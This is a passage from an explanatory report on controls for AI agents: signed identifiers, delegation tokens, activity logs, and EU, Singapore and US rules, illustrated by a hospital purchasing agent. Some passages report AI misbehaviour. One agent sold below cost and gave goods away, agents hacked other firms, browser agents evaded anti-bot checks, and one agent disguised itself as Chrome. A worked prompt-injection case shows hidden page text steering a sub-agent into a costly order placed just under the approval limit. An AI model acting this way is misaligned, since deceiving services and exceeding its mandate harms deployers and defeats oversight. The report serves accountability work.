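# Technical controls for AI agents and how regulators can verify them

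## What AI agents are, who runs them and what the law asks

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools, with limited human supervision. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent asked to keep a hospital's wards stocked with gloves can check the stock, search suppliers' websites, compare prices, place an order and pay for it, without anyone checking these steps before the delivery arrives. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers, process invoices and sort job applications. Because agents change things outside the computer they run on and cannot always undo those changes, lawmakers in several countries want others to be able to identify agents, read records of what they did, monitor them as they work, rely on them to refuse forbidden tasks, and stop them.

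### How an agent works

Every agent contains a model, now usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A model alone cannot carry out a task such as buying a box of gloves. It becomes an agent when combined with a scaffold, the software that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act. Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance, similarly lists an agent's parts as a model, instructions, memory, planning and tools.

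In each round of the loop, the scaffold sends the model the goal, the standing instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with text that may include a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, such as run a search, change a file or make a payment. The scaffold passes the request to the right tool and adds the result to the record for the next round. The rounds continue until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the scaffold stops the loop.

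An agent's model can act on a bank account only by writing a request, which ordinary software then carries out. Before that happens, other software can record the request, hold it for a person to review, or reject it. This checkpoint is less useful when the tool is broad, because a single call to a tool that runs any program the model writes can contain a hundred separate actions.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits of an agent: it splits a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. It treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a bare language model. Agents vary in autonomy, from those that ask for confirmation before every action to those that complete a long task alone.

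Suppose a hospital hands its routine purchasing to such an agent. Each morning the agent checks the stock system and buys whatever is running short from suppliers' websites. A person must approve any order over €2,000. To compare prices, the agent starts sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. Each sub-agent visits one supplier's website and reports back.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried something close to this in 2025, when it put Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The business did much better in Anthropic's own offices with newer models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The same set-up then lost over $1,000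 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved since, but this mix of general competence and strange lapses is a good reason for the hospital to want a spending limit that does not depend on the model's judgement.

### The parties around an agent

Six parties have some control over the hospital's agent, and each sees a different part of what the agent does. The model provider trains the model and usually runs it for customers. It sees the text that goes into and out of the model, but not what happens to an order afterwards. It can train the model to refuse certain tasks and cut off a customer's access. The agent provider, often the same company, writes the scaffold and sells the finished product. It sees the tool calls, at least when the scaffold runs on its own servers, and can limit the agent's tools or switch the product off.

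The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work, here the hospital. It handed over the supplier accounts and the payment card, so it can take them back. It also sees the delivery, the invoice and the empty shelf, which the companies upstream do not see. A deployer does not have to run any of the software. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in November 2026, the deployer is whoever is responsible for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes the guidelines as saying that this "does not necessarily require technical control". The user, a clerk in the purchasing department, sees the agent's messages and can usually cancel a task, but may not know that the sub-agents exist.

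The service operator runs the website, interface or tool that the agent acts on, in this case the glove supplier's. It sees orders arrive, perhaps with nothing to mark them as an agent's, and it can reject an order or close an account. The compute provider owns the machines on which the model or the scaffold runs. It sees who rents them, how heavily they are used and where their traffic goes, but ordinarily doesn't read the content. It can switch off a machine to stop the agent, but this also stops everything else on that machine, and an agent with a copy on another company's machines will keep running.

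No party in this chain knows everything about how an agent is built and used. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model providers hold most of the technical knowledge, while system providers and deployers know the circumstances of use. They argue that agents widen this gap, because some risks arise only once a model is combined with a particular scaffold and tools. Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, concludes that model providers bear a particular responsibility, since they have the expertise and the money. That is reasonable when the weakness is in the model, such as one that suppliers can too easily talk into a bad deal, but it does little about a deployer's mistake, such as a hospital giving its agent the wrong payment card.

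### Five controls

The controls that laws and bills call for act at different moments and lie in different hands.

| Control | What it is for | When it acts | Who must operate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Show others that an agent is acting and, in stronger forms, which one and who answers for it | Before an action, when the agent presents itself | The agent provider or deployer attaches them; the service operator checks them |
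| Activity logs | Let people reconstruct what the agent did | Software writes them during an action; people read them afterwards | The agent provider builds the logging; the deployer keeps the records |
| Real-time monitoring | Catch a harmful action and hold or block it | During an action | The agent provider or deployer; the model provider for traffic through the model |
| Refusals and permission limits | Keep the agent from forbidden tasks | Before an action | The model provider trains refusals; the agent provider and deployer set permissions |
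| Shutdown | End the agent's operation, including its sub-agents, credentials and pending orders | During an action, or after something has gone wrong | Whoever controls the running software and the credentials, which may be several parties at once |

A refusal is a model's decision, produced by training, not to carry out a request. A permission denial is a block that software outside the model imposes, whatever the model decides. For example, the hospital's payment software rejects an unapproved order for €2,001, however good the model's reasons for it. The controls also depend on one another. The hospital cannot shut down sub-agents that it cannot list, and a log without identifiers shows that an agent bought gloves but not which one.

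### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers agents through two categories that it defines, although it does not define agents themselves. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. The hospital's agent is an AI system with a general-purpose model inside it, so the Act imposes duties at both levels, possibly on two different companies.

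Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose models. Every provider must supply technical documentation, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, test them against attack, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to Nannini and colleagues, this class includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and any others that the Commission designates. A model's autonomy and access to tools can determine whether the Commission designates it. The duties already apply, and the Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

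The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the systemic-risk duties in detail. Signing it is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues hold that complying with the Code gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act, while Nannini and colleagues more cautiously call it an indicative route to compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 model providers that have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and report that Meta has declined.

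Signatories must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must test each model as it will be used, with tools and scaffold where relevant, and send the AI Office both a general safety framework and a report on each model. The Code lists methods of identifying agents and tools for monitoring incidents among the possible safeguards, but makes none of these compulsory.

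Chapter III covers high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside certification under certain EU product laws, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if its purpose falls within one of the eight areas of Annex III, which include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Nannini and colleagues class an agent that screens CVs as high-risk but not one that summarises meeting notes, though the software may be identical. They class clinical agents as high-risk under the medical device rules, but an agent that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness. The hospital's purchasing agent resembles the invoice agent more than the clinical one, so it is probably not subject to the high-risk duties, which include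 automatic logging under Article 12 and human oversight under Article 14.

Under draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough. A company that sells an all-purpose office agent could therefore have high-risk duties even if this hospital uses it only to buy gloves. If the hospital uses the agent to rank job applicants, Article 25 can make the hospital itself the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way.

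None of the high-risk duties applies yet. In June 2026 the EU's legislators adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. Transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, so an agent that corresponds with a supplier's sales clerk must make clear that it is an AI system. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for most systems, but the AI Office does so when one company makes both the model and the system built on it.

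### Whether the Act fits agents

The European Commission sees no need for a separate category for AI agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the definitions of AI system and general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents fall under the definitions, but argue that agents fit poorly with the Act's assumptions that a system's boundary can be drawn when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that duties divide cleanly among the people involved. The hospital's agent visits new websites every week and starts new sub-agents every morning, so a check before sale covers only part of what it will do.

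Their best evidence is the text of the Act. The provider of a high-risk system must design it for human oversight and may leave some of the measures to the deployer, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to put them in place. To design that oversight well, the provider needs detailed knowledge of how the underlying model behaves, and the disclosure duties on model providers are too limited to supply it. Providers must report a serious incident if they can establish a causal link to their system or model, but harm from an agent may come from a combination of the model, a tool and the setting. Classification is also uncertain. In an expert review of 106 AI uses that the paper cites, nearly 40 per cent could not be clearly classified.

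The paper is less persuasive on accuracy, at least for an agent like the hospital's. It objects that the Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a right answer, which may not exist when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance. Purchasing is mostly easier to judge, because the hospital can check whether the right gloves arrived at a permitted price.

Nannini and colleagues take a position between the two. They think the existing requirements address agents in principle, and they tell providers to start with a full inventory of what the agent does, which data and systems it touches and whom it affects. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

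The disagreement is more about whether anyone can comply with the Act than about whether it covers agents. Companies will not have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) calls for technical standards that explicitly address agents before then, and for AI Office guidance for model providers in the meantime. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office is already investigating two model providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, after their agents hacked other firms. It also notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

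### Singapore's voluntary framework and the American patchwork

Singapore has issued guidance on AI agents rather than imposing legal duties. On 22 January 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, developed by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The official announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. The framework is aimed at any organisation that deploys agents, whether it built or bought them, whereas the EU Act focuses mostly on providers. Withers' *Singapore's Framework For Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists the Singapore framework's four parts: assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable end-user responsibility.

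A hospital that followed the framework would first ask whether purchasing is suitable for an agent. It would then limit the tools and systems the agent can access, and write a fixed procedure for it to follow instead of letting it plan every step. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI* also lists human approval checkpoints, tests before launch, continuous monitoring and staff training among the framework's measures. IMDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well so far. For example, a clerk who has approved many sensible orders may approve the next one without reading it.

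The framework's advice is sensible. Because it carries no penalties, IMDA can revise it quickly, but it is also easy to ignore. IMDA calls the framework a living document. In October 2026 it added a guide to testing agents and announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, as AsiaOne reported in *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), published the same month, suggests that the approach may not stay wholly voluntary.

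The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes a patchwork of state laws, with risk-based rules in Colorado, California, New York and Texas. It also describes a presidential order of June 2026 that provides for a voluntary framework, including government access to the most advanced models 30 days before release. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) surveys pending federal proposals that would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require audits of AI developers, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a means of shutting their systems down, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the federal standards institute write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. None of the three was law at the start of December 2026. The AI Kill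 Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors was rewriting it, possibly without the other.

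## Agent identifiers: showing that an agent is acting and who answers for it

When the hospital's purchasing agent visits a glove supplier's website, the supplier's server receives several page requests and then an order. These can look identical to requests from a clerk's browser. An agent identifier, a piece of data attached to the agent's requests, would let the supplier apply special rules to agents, or find someone to call if an agent places the same order forty times. A regulator could use the identifier to connect complaints from several suppliers to a single agent.

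### What an identifier contains

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write in *Visibility into AI Agents* that anyone designing an identifier has to decide which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is.

An identifier's form depends on the output. An image can carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that users can often remove. A request to a website can carry a header, a line of text sent with the request. Not every output needs an identifier. The paper singles out significant ones, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing power. For the hospital, that covers orders and emails to sales staff, but probably not the agent's notes on the hospital's stock. In a payment, the bank, the supplier or both could see the identifier. If the supplier uses an agent to take orders, that agent may need to see it too.

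The weakest identifier shows only that some agent was involved. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, argue for identifying the instance, which is roughly one user's session with its own history. This matters when, for example, two hospitals run the same product and a malicious website hijacks only one of their agents. Existing labels do not provide this detail. A customer account does not distinguish between one customer's agents, and an access token for one supplier's website is not recognised by another's.

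An identifier can also link to an agent card, a record that describes the agent, its permissions and the parties responsible. *Visibility into AI Agents* groups the possible contents under three headings, which might look like this for the hospital:

| Part of the card | Possible contents | Entry for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying system | Test results, past incidents, models it builds on | Model name and version; one earlier case of over-ordering |
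| This instance | Who or what started it, its goal, tools, permissions and lifetime | Started by the purchasing department; can order and pay; a person approves orders over €2,000 |
| Parties involved | User, developers, compute provider | The hospital, the agent provider and a contact for faults |

The most useful entry on a sub-agent's card may be the agent that started it. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a user whose agent starts sub-agents with several different providers to make scam phone calls. If each sub-agent's ID links to its parent's, the police can trace one call to the person behind all of them. The paper acknowledges that internet addresses might lead to the same person, but more slowly. It also notes that a user can break the link by copying text into a new session by hand, or by choosing providers that do not issue IDs.

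An agent card's accuracy depends on the people who maintain it. OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks. Independent certifiers could check agent cards, but website certifiers have a discouraging record. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A regulator that relied on agent cards would have to inspect the certifiers as well.

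### A signed request, step by step

Many automated visitors already identify themselves with a User-Agent string, a short label that a browser or program sends with each request, but anyone can copy it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent may also have an honest reason to send Chrome's label, because it runs on Chrome's software and needs pages to display properly. Identifying agents by internet address is not much more reliable, since many customers of a cloud company may share addresses. A separate password for each website would be harder to copy, but an agent that visits thousands of websites cannot arrange one with each.

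Meunier, of the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose digital signatures instead. Their draft builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. The draft belongs to Web Bot Auth, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A private key makes the signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. An order from the hospital's agent would go through five steps.

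1. **Creating the key.** The agent provider creates a key pair. It keeps the private key where the agent's software can use it, and publishes the public key in a list at a fixed address on its own website. No outside authority issues the key or vets its owner.
2. **Signing the request.** The agent's software prepares a request to the supplier. It signs the name of the supplier's site, the address of the key list, the time of signing and an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead. It also includes a fingerprint of the key, so that the supplier knows which one to use.
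3. **Looking up the key.** The supplier's server reads the address, fetches the list over a secure connection and finds the key that matches the fingerprint. It can save the list for later requests.
4. **Checking the signature.** The server uses the public key to check that the signature matches the signed parts of the request and has not expired. If anyone has altered those parts, the check fails.
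5. **Granting or denying access.** The supplier applies its own policy. It can accept the request, limit how many the agent may send, ask for a new signature or turn the agent away.

The minimum signature is too weak for purchases. It covers the name of the supplier's site but not the page or the contents of the order, so someone who intercepts a signed request could reuse the signature on a different order at that supplier until the signature expires. The draft lets agents also sign the page and a digest of the contents, but doesn't require this because most automated traffic only reads pages. A supplier that takes orders from agents should require both.

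### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controls a key on the published list signed the parts of the request it covers. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The identifier is the address of the key list, so if an agent provider uses one list for all its customers, the supplier cannot tell one hospital from another.

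The supplier also cannot tell which model wrote the order. That would require attestation, which is signed evidence of the software running on a machine. Nor can the supplier tell whether the order matches what the hospital wanted. If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into ordering 5,000 boxes of gloves when the hospital needs 50, the agent's software still signs the order, and the signature is valid. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a stronger scheme that ties an agent to its operator's biometric data and to the exact program it runs. This would prevent someone from swapping the program, but an agent fooled by misleading text may still be running the exact program that the hospital approved.

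Signing does little against people who want to hide. They can abandon one address and set up another, or leave their requests unsigned. Meunier and Major write that their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". They also warn that an unsigned request is no evidence that its sender is automated, human or evading anything. The supplier therefore gains more from a list of agents it trusts than from a blocklist.

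Service operators could give agents a reason to identify themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests limiting how many requests an unidentified visitor can send, which would barely affect a human shopper but would slow an agent. The paper still recommends that services admit agents without IDs. It also advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence, because someone could use a stolen ID to frame an innocent user.

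### How authority passes from the hospital to its agents

The supplier also needs to know that the hospital has authorised the agent to buy gloves. Web Bot Auth does not cover authorisation, which other systems handle, most commonly OAuth 2.0. With OAuth, a traveller can let a calendar app read her airline bookings without giving it her airline password. The app receives a token, a piece of data that it shows to the airline and that grants only the access she agreed to. An extension called OpenID Connect adds a token that identifies the user.

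*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adapts these standards to agents. In its design, the hospital's purchasing manager logs in through an identity provider, the service that handles staff log-ins, and registers the agent there. She then signs a delegation token, which refers to one token that identifies her and another that identifies the agent. The delegation token can also set limits on the agent, for example that it may order only from five named suppliers, spend no more than €2,000 per order and place no orders after six o'clock this evening. A supplier that trusts the identity provider can check all of this before it accepts an order. It would reject an order for €2,300 even if the hospital's own software had let it through.

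Giving the agent a card number and telling it to stay within budget leaves the limit to the model's judgement. South and colleagues prefer limits that ordinary software can enforce. They accept that a manager will find it easier to describe limits in everyday language, so they suggest that a language model translate her description into formal rules for her to review.

Telling the other party about an agent's limits can also prevent honest mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the full patient record, which includes a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It makes a recommendation without using the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that the agent did not use all the information. If this limit had been disclosed, the portal could have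 asked a person to review the video.

Authority should shrink as it passes down a chain of agents. The sub-agent that compares prices on one supplier's website does not need to spend money, so its token could look like this beside the main agent's:

| | Purchasing agent | Price-checking sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Five | One |
| Actions | Search, order and pay | Search |
| Spending limit | €2,000 per order | None allowed |
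| Expiry | Six o'clock this evening | After 20 minutes |

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, would require services to check the entire chain of delegation and confirm that nobody passed on more authority than they had. If an attacker took over the price-checking sub-agent, the supplier would refuse any order it tried to place. The proposal also recommends time limits and allows services to cap the length of the chain.

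This rule does not limit total spending. If the purchasing agent gives ten sub-agents permission to place orders of up to €2,000, no sub-agent has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend €20,000 at once. The hospital needs a shared budget that every order draws on, so a central system must track the spending.

The supporting technology is also incomplete. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that ordinary OAuth tokens cannot link an agent's activity across services or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that no technical standard covers delegation end to end. It adds that the EU AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. A perfect chain of tokens would help a court establish who authorised an action, but not necessarily who is liable for it.

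### Revocation

The hospital may need to withdraw a token before it expires, for instance when a supplier reports strange orders. In South and colleagues' design, the token can name an address where suppliers check whether it is still valid. Suppliers must check before accepting each order, because an earlier answer won't show that the hospital has since withdrawn the token. When a sub-agent places the order, the supplier must also check the tokens further up the chain. Short expiry times limit the damage if a supplier forgets to check.

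Withdrawing a signing key is harder because Meunier and Major's draft has no revocation mechanism. If a thief copies the agent provider's private key, the provider can remove the matching public key from its list, but each supplier will accept the stolen key until its saved copy of the list expires. The draft's sample list has a lifetime of one day. The provider can't alert suppliers through the protocol, so it would have to phone or email them.

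A supplier that cannot reach the list must keep using its saved copy. Otherwise a fault on the provider's website would cancel all the provider's keys, and the hospital's legitimate orders would fail. But the saved copy may still list a stolen key that the provider has removed, so a regulator should ask how long such a key would keep working in practice. The regulator could find out by having the provider remove a test key and timing how long suppliers accept it.

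### The loss of anonymity

Identifiers let people track agents, and an agent's activity can reveal a lot about its user. A supplier that recognises the hospital's agent across visits could work out which supplies are running low and raise its prices. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could also use leaked records to find out which websites a valuable agent visits, then plant malicious instructions there. For individuals, the paper is more concerned about personal safety and whistleblowing. *IDs for AI Systems* adds that companies might put information about users into IDs because it correlates with fraud, then use it to rank users and unfairly deny some of them service.

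Some of these risks are manageable, because linking an agent to a person does not require publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity of an agent's user and release it only for a legal claim or investigation, much as a registry holds the details of drivers who display only a number plate. Verifiable credentials, a format for signed claims, let an agent prove one fact about its user, such as employment at a hospital, without revealing the user's other details. Meunier and Major recommend that keys represent a company or a role, never an individual.

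*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a website separate wanted from unwanted automated traffic, and limit its volume, without linking any request to a particular sender. This would suit the sub-agent that only reads prices, but it would not help a supplier find out who placed a fraudulent order.

The best compromise is to require more identification where the stakes are higher. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends IDs mainly for agents that make large financial transactions or contact people, and for now it recommends only limited experiments. For the hospital's orders, privacy is a weak objection because the supplier already has the hospital's name, delivery address and payment details. Privacy is a much stronger objection to a rule that every agent must identify itself to read a public web page.

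### Standards and adoption

The internet standards are late. The IETF working group began in October 2025 and planned to submit its authentication standard for approval by the end of April 2026, according to its *Web Bot Auth* page. The group's first official version of Meunier and Major's draft is dated 1 September 2026, and the group had not yet submitted it for approval. The IETF's agenda for the group's July meeting gave the signed and anonymous approaches 40 minutes each, so even the basic direction may still be undecided. Some companies already send signatures in a format from earlier drafts, and the current draft lets websites accept that format.

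IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a machine-readable card with an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. This would help a website manage traffic, but it covers much less than the card in *Visibility into AI Agents*, which can also include an agent's permissions, past incidents and human oversight.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looking at how organisations can identify their own agents. In February, its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and how to issue and revoke keys. It proposed building on existing standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect.

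The proposed project would help the hospital manage its purchasing agent but would do little for the glove supplier. Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents within an enterprise and leave public-facing agents to possible later work. The first phase excludes "external agents from untrusted sources", which for a supplier includes every visiting agent it has not dealt with before.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. The notice describes a demonstration project that NIST was still planning. A demonstration would show companies how to combine existing products but would not require anyone to use them.

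The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most did not by default disclose to users or third parties that they were AI. It also found that some providers had designed browser agents to get past websites' anti-bot checks. Better standards will not change this unless providers have a reason to adopt them.

### Legal duties to identify agents

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure when an AI system interacts directly with people, unless the context makes it obvious that they are dealing with AI. This duty applies to the agent's emails to a supplier's sales clerk. It probably does not apply when the agent orders through the website and only software handles the order, because no person is interacting with the agent.

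Article 50 therefore requires only the least specific kind of identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that people may know they are dealing with an AI system without knowing which one. The clerk could learn that she is writing to an AI system, but not which company built it or whom to call if it malfunctions. A regulator could check compliance fairly easily by posing as a supplier and reading the agents' messages.

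US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which concerns organisations that have agents on their networks, on 3 September 2026. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the bill would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, including a continuous, machine-readable inventory of all of an organisation's agents. The hospital's inventory would have to include the sub-agents that its purchasing agent starts each morning and any agents that came inside other companies' software.

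Sabin reports that the bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Gottheimer therefore exaggerated when he said, according to IANS, that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". Driving licences work because a public authority issues them and the police can stop drivers who have none, whereas most companies could ignore these standards without penalty.

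### When a platform wants to keep an agent out

A website that can recognise agents can also exclude them, including agents that compete with its own. For example, Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose built-in agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the customer and so has the customer's permission to use the account. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, but an appeals court put the order on hold.

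Both companies have a point. Amazon cannot investigate a faulty purchase or limit an agent's traffic if the agent is disguised. But if Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it with a single rule, and customers would have had to do their own shopping or use an assistant that Amazon allowed. Requiring agents to identify themselves without limiting a platform's right to refuse them would give the largest platforms a say over which agents people can use. The IETF has asked its working group to consider how signed requests affect the openness of the web and to avoid creating bottlenecks, but a technical standard cannot force a shop to admit an agent.

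The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner released on 29 June, would combine identification of agents with a right of access to platforms (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). Platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to provide an interface for independent agents, and users could choose their own agent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In return, agent providers would have to register their agents with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

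The agents would have to keep real-time records for their users, protect users' data and avoid acting against users' interests. They could not pass authority to another agent without the user's express permission, which the user could withdraw. Independent bodies could certify that an agent meets these duties, and a court would then presume that it complies unless someone proved otherwise. The quality of the certifiers would therefore be very important, given what happened with TRUSTe.

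The draft's approach is fairer than a duty to identify alone, because an agent that identifies itself gets something in return. The draft would not cover the hospital's glove supplier unless the supplier had 50 million US customers, so smaller sites could still turn agents away. Goodman doubts that the conditions for this approach are in place even for the large platforms. Providers cannot yet reliably keep agents faithful to their users or verify that the agents have been faithful, and the EU has struggled to enforce similar access rules against Apple and Meta under its Digital Markets Act.

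## Activity logs: what is recorded, for how long, and how changes are detected

An identifier lets the glove supplier find out whose agent placed an order. To learn why the agent placed it and who allowed it, someone has to read the agent's activity log, a stored record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and changes of state. The log helps a regulator only if it contains the right details, still exists when the regulator asks for it, and shows whether anyone has altered it.

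### One entry, field by field

Suppose the hospital's agent orders 400 boxes of gloves for €2,340. The order is over the €2,000 limit, so the purchasing manager has to approve it. A good log could record the order and an earlier price check by one of the agent's sub-agents as follows.

| Field | Order by the purchasing agent | Price check by a sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07 | 08:52:31 |
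| Agent | Purchasing agent, session A-17 | Price checker, session B-03 |
| Versions | Model and scaffold, with release dates | Model and scaffold, with release dates |
| Parent agent | None; the morning schedule started it | Purchasing agent, session A-17 |
| Source of the instruction | Stock rule: reorder below 200 boxes | Task from session A-17 |
| Tool call | Place order: 400 boxes, €2,340 | Open the supplier's price page |
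| Result | Accepted, with the supplier's order number | Text of the page: €5.85 a box |
| Permission used | One-off token for this order | Search-only token, valid until 09:10 |
| Human approval | Purchasing manager, 09:12:40 | None needed |

The log needs to include the versions because a new model or scaffold can change how the agent behaves. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a log format with separate fields for the model the scaffold requested and the model that answered. These can differ when the scaffold requests a model by its general name and the provider supplies its latest release. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company, and designed their format mainly for coding agents, but most of it would suit a purchasing agent.

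One log format records a tool call and its result as two events with a shared identifier. If a hospital's agent calls a tool to order supplies and the scaffold crashes before the result is recorded, the log contains a call without a result. The hospital then knows to ask the supplier whether the order arrived.

The source of the instruction matters because an agent takes in text from many places. An order that began with a sentence on a supplier's website, rather than with the hospital's stock rule, may be the result of an attack. For approvals, Kainan and Hershman cite a checklist from OWASP, a software security organisation, under which logs of security-critical actions should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision.

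A log can also cover what happens between tool calls. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) suggests separate categories for the agent's written reasoning, its criticism of its own work and its changes to memory. The memory entries could explain why an agent still avoids a supplier it had trouble with in March. The written reasoning is also worth keeping, but an investigator should treat it with caution because it may not reflect what produced the action.

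### The link from parent to sub-agent

Suppose a supplier's page contains hidden text claiming that the usual gloves are sold out everywhere and that the only substitute costs €9 a box. A sub-agent reads the page and reports this. The purchasing agent then orders 200 boxes for €1,800, which needs no approval.

If the hospital keeps only final outputs, it has an order confirmation that looks normal. The purchasing agent's log also shows that a sub-agent reported a price of €9, but only the sub-agent's log contains the hidden text. If thirty sub-agents ran that morning and their logs do not record which agent started them, the hospital may have to search all thirty logs, as well as those of every other agent in the building.

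Kainan and Hershman describe the same problem in software. A malicious instruction, an unapproved model or a skipped approval can change the code an agent produces without leaving a trace in the code. Running the agent again will not establish what happened, because the same request can lead to different steps. In the hospital's case, the supplier may also have changed the page.

The field linking a sub-agent to its parent is optional in Kainan and Hershman's format, as are the fields for the agent's identity and the model. The compulsory fields are the session's identifier, the scaffold's name and version, and a timeline of at least one event. A regulator that adopted the format should make the parent field compulsory for every sub-agent. The scaffold should fill it in when it starts the sub-agent, because the connection is hard to work out later. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there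 were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 require

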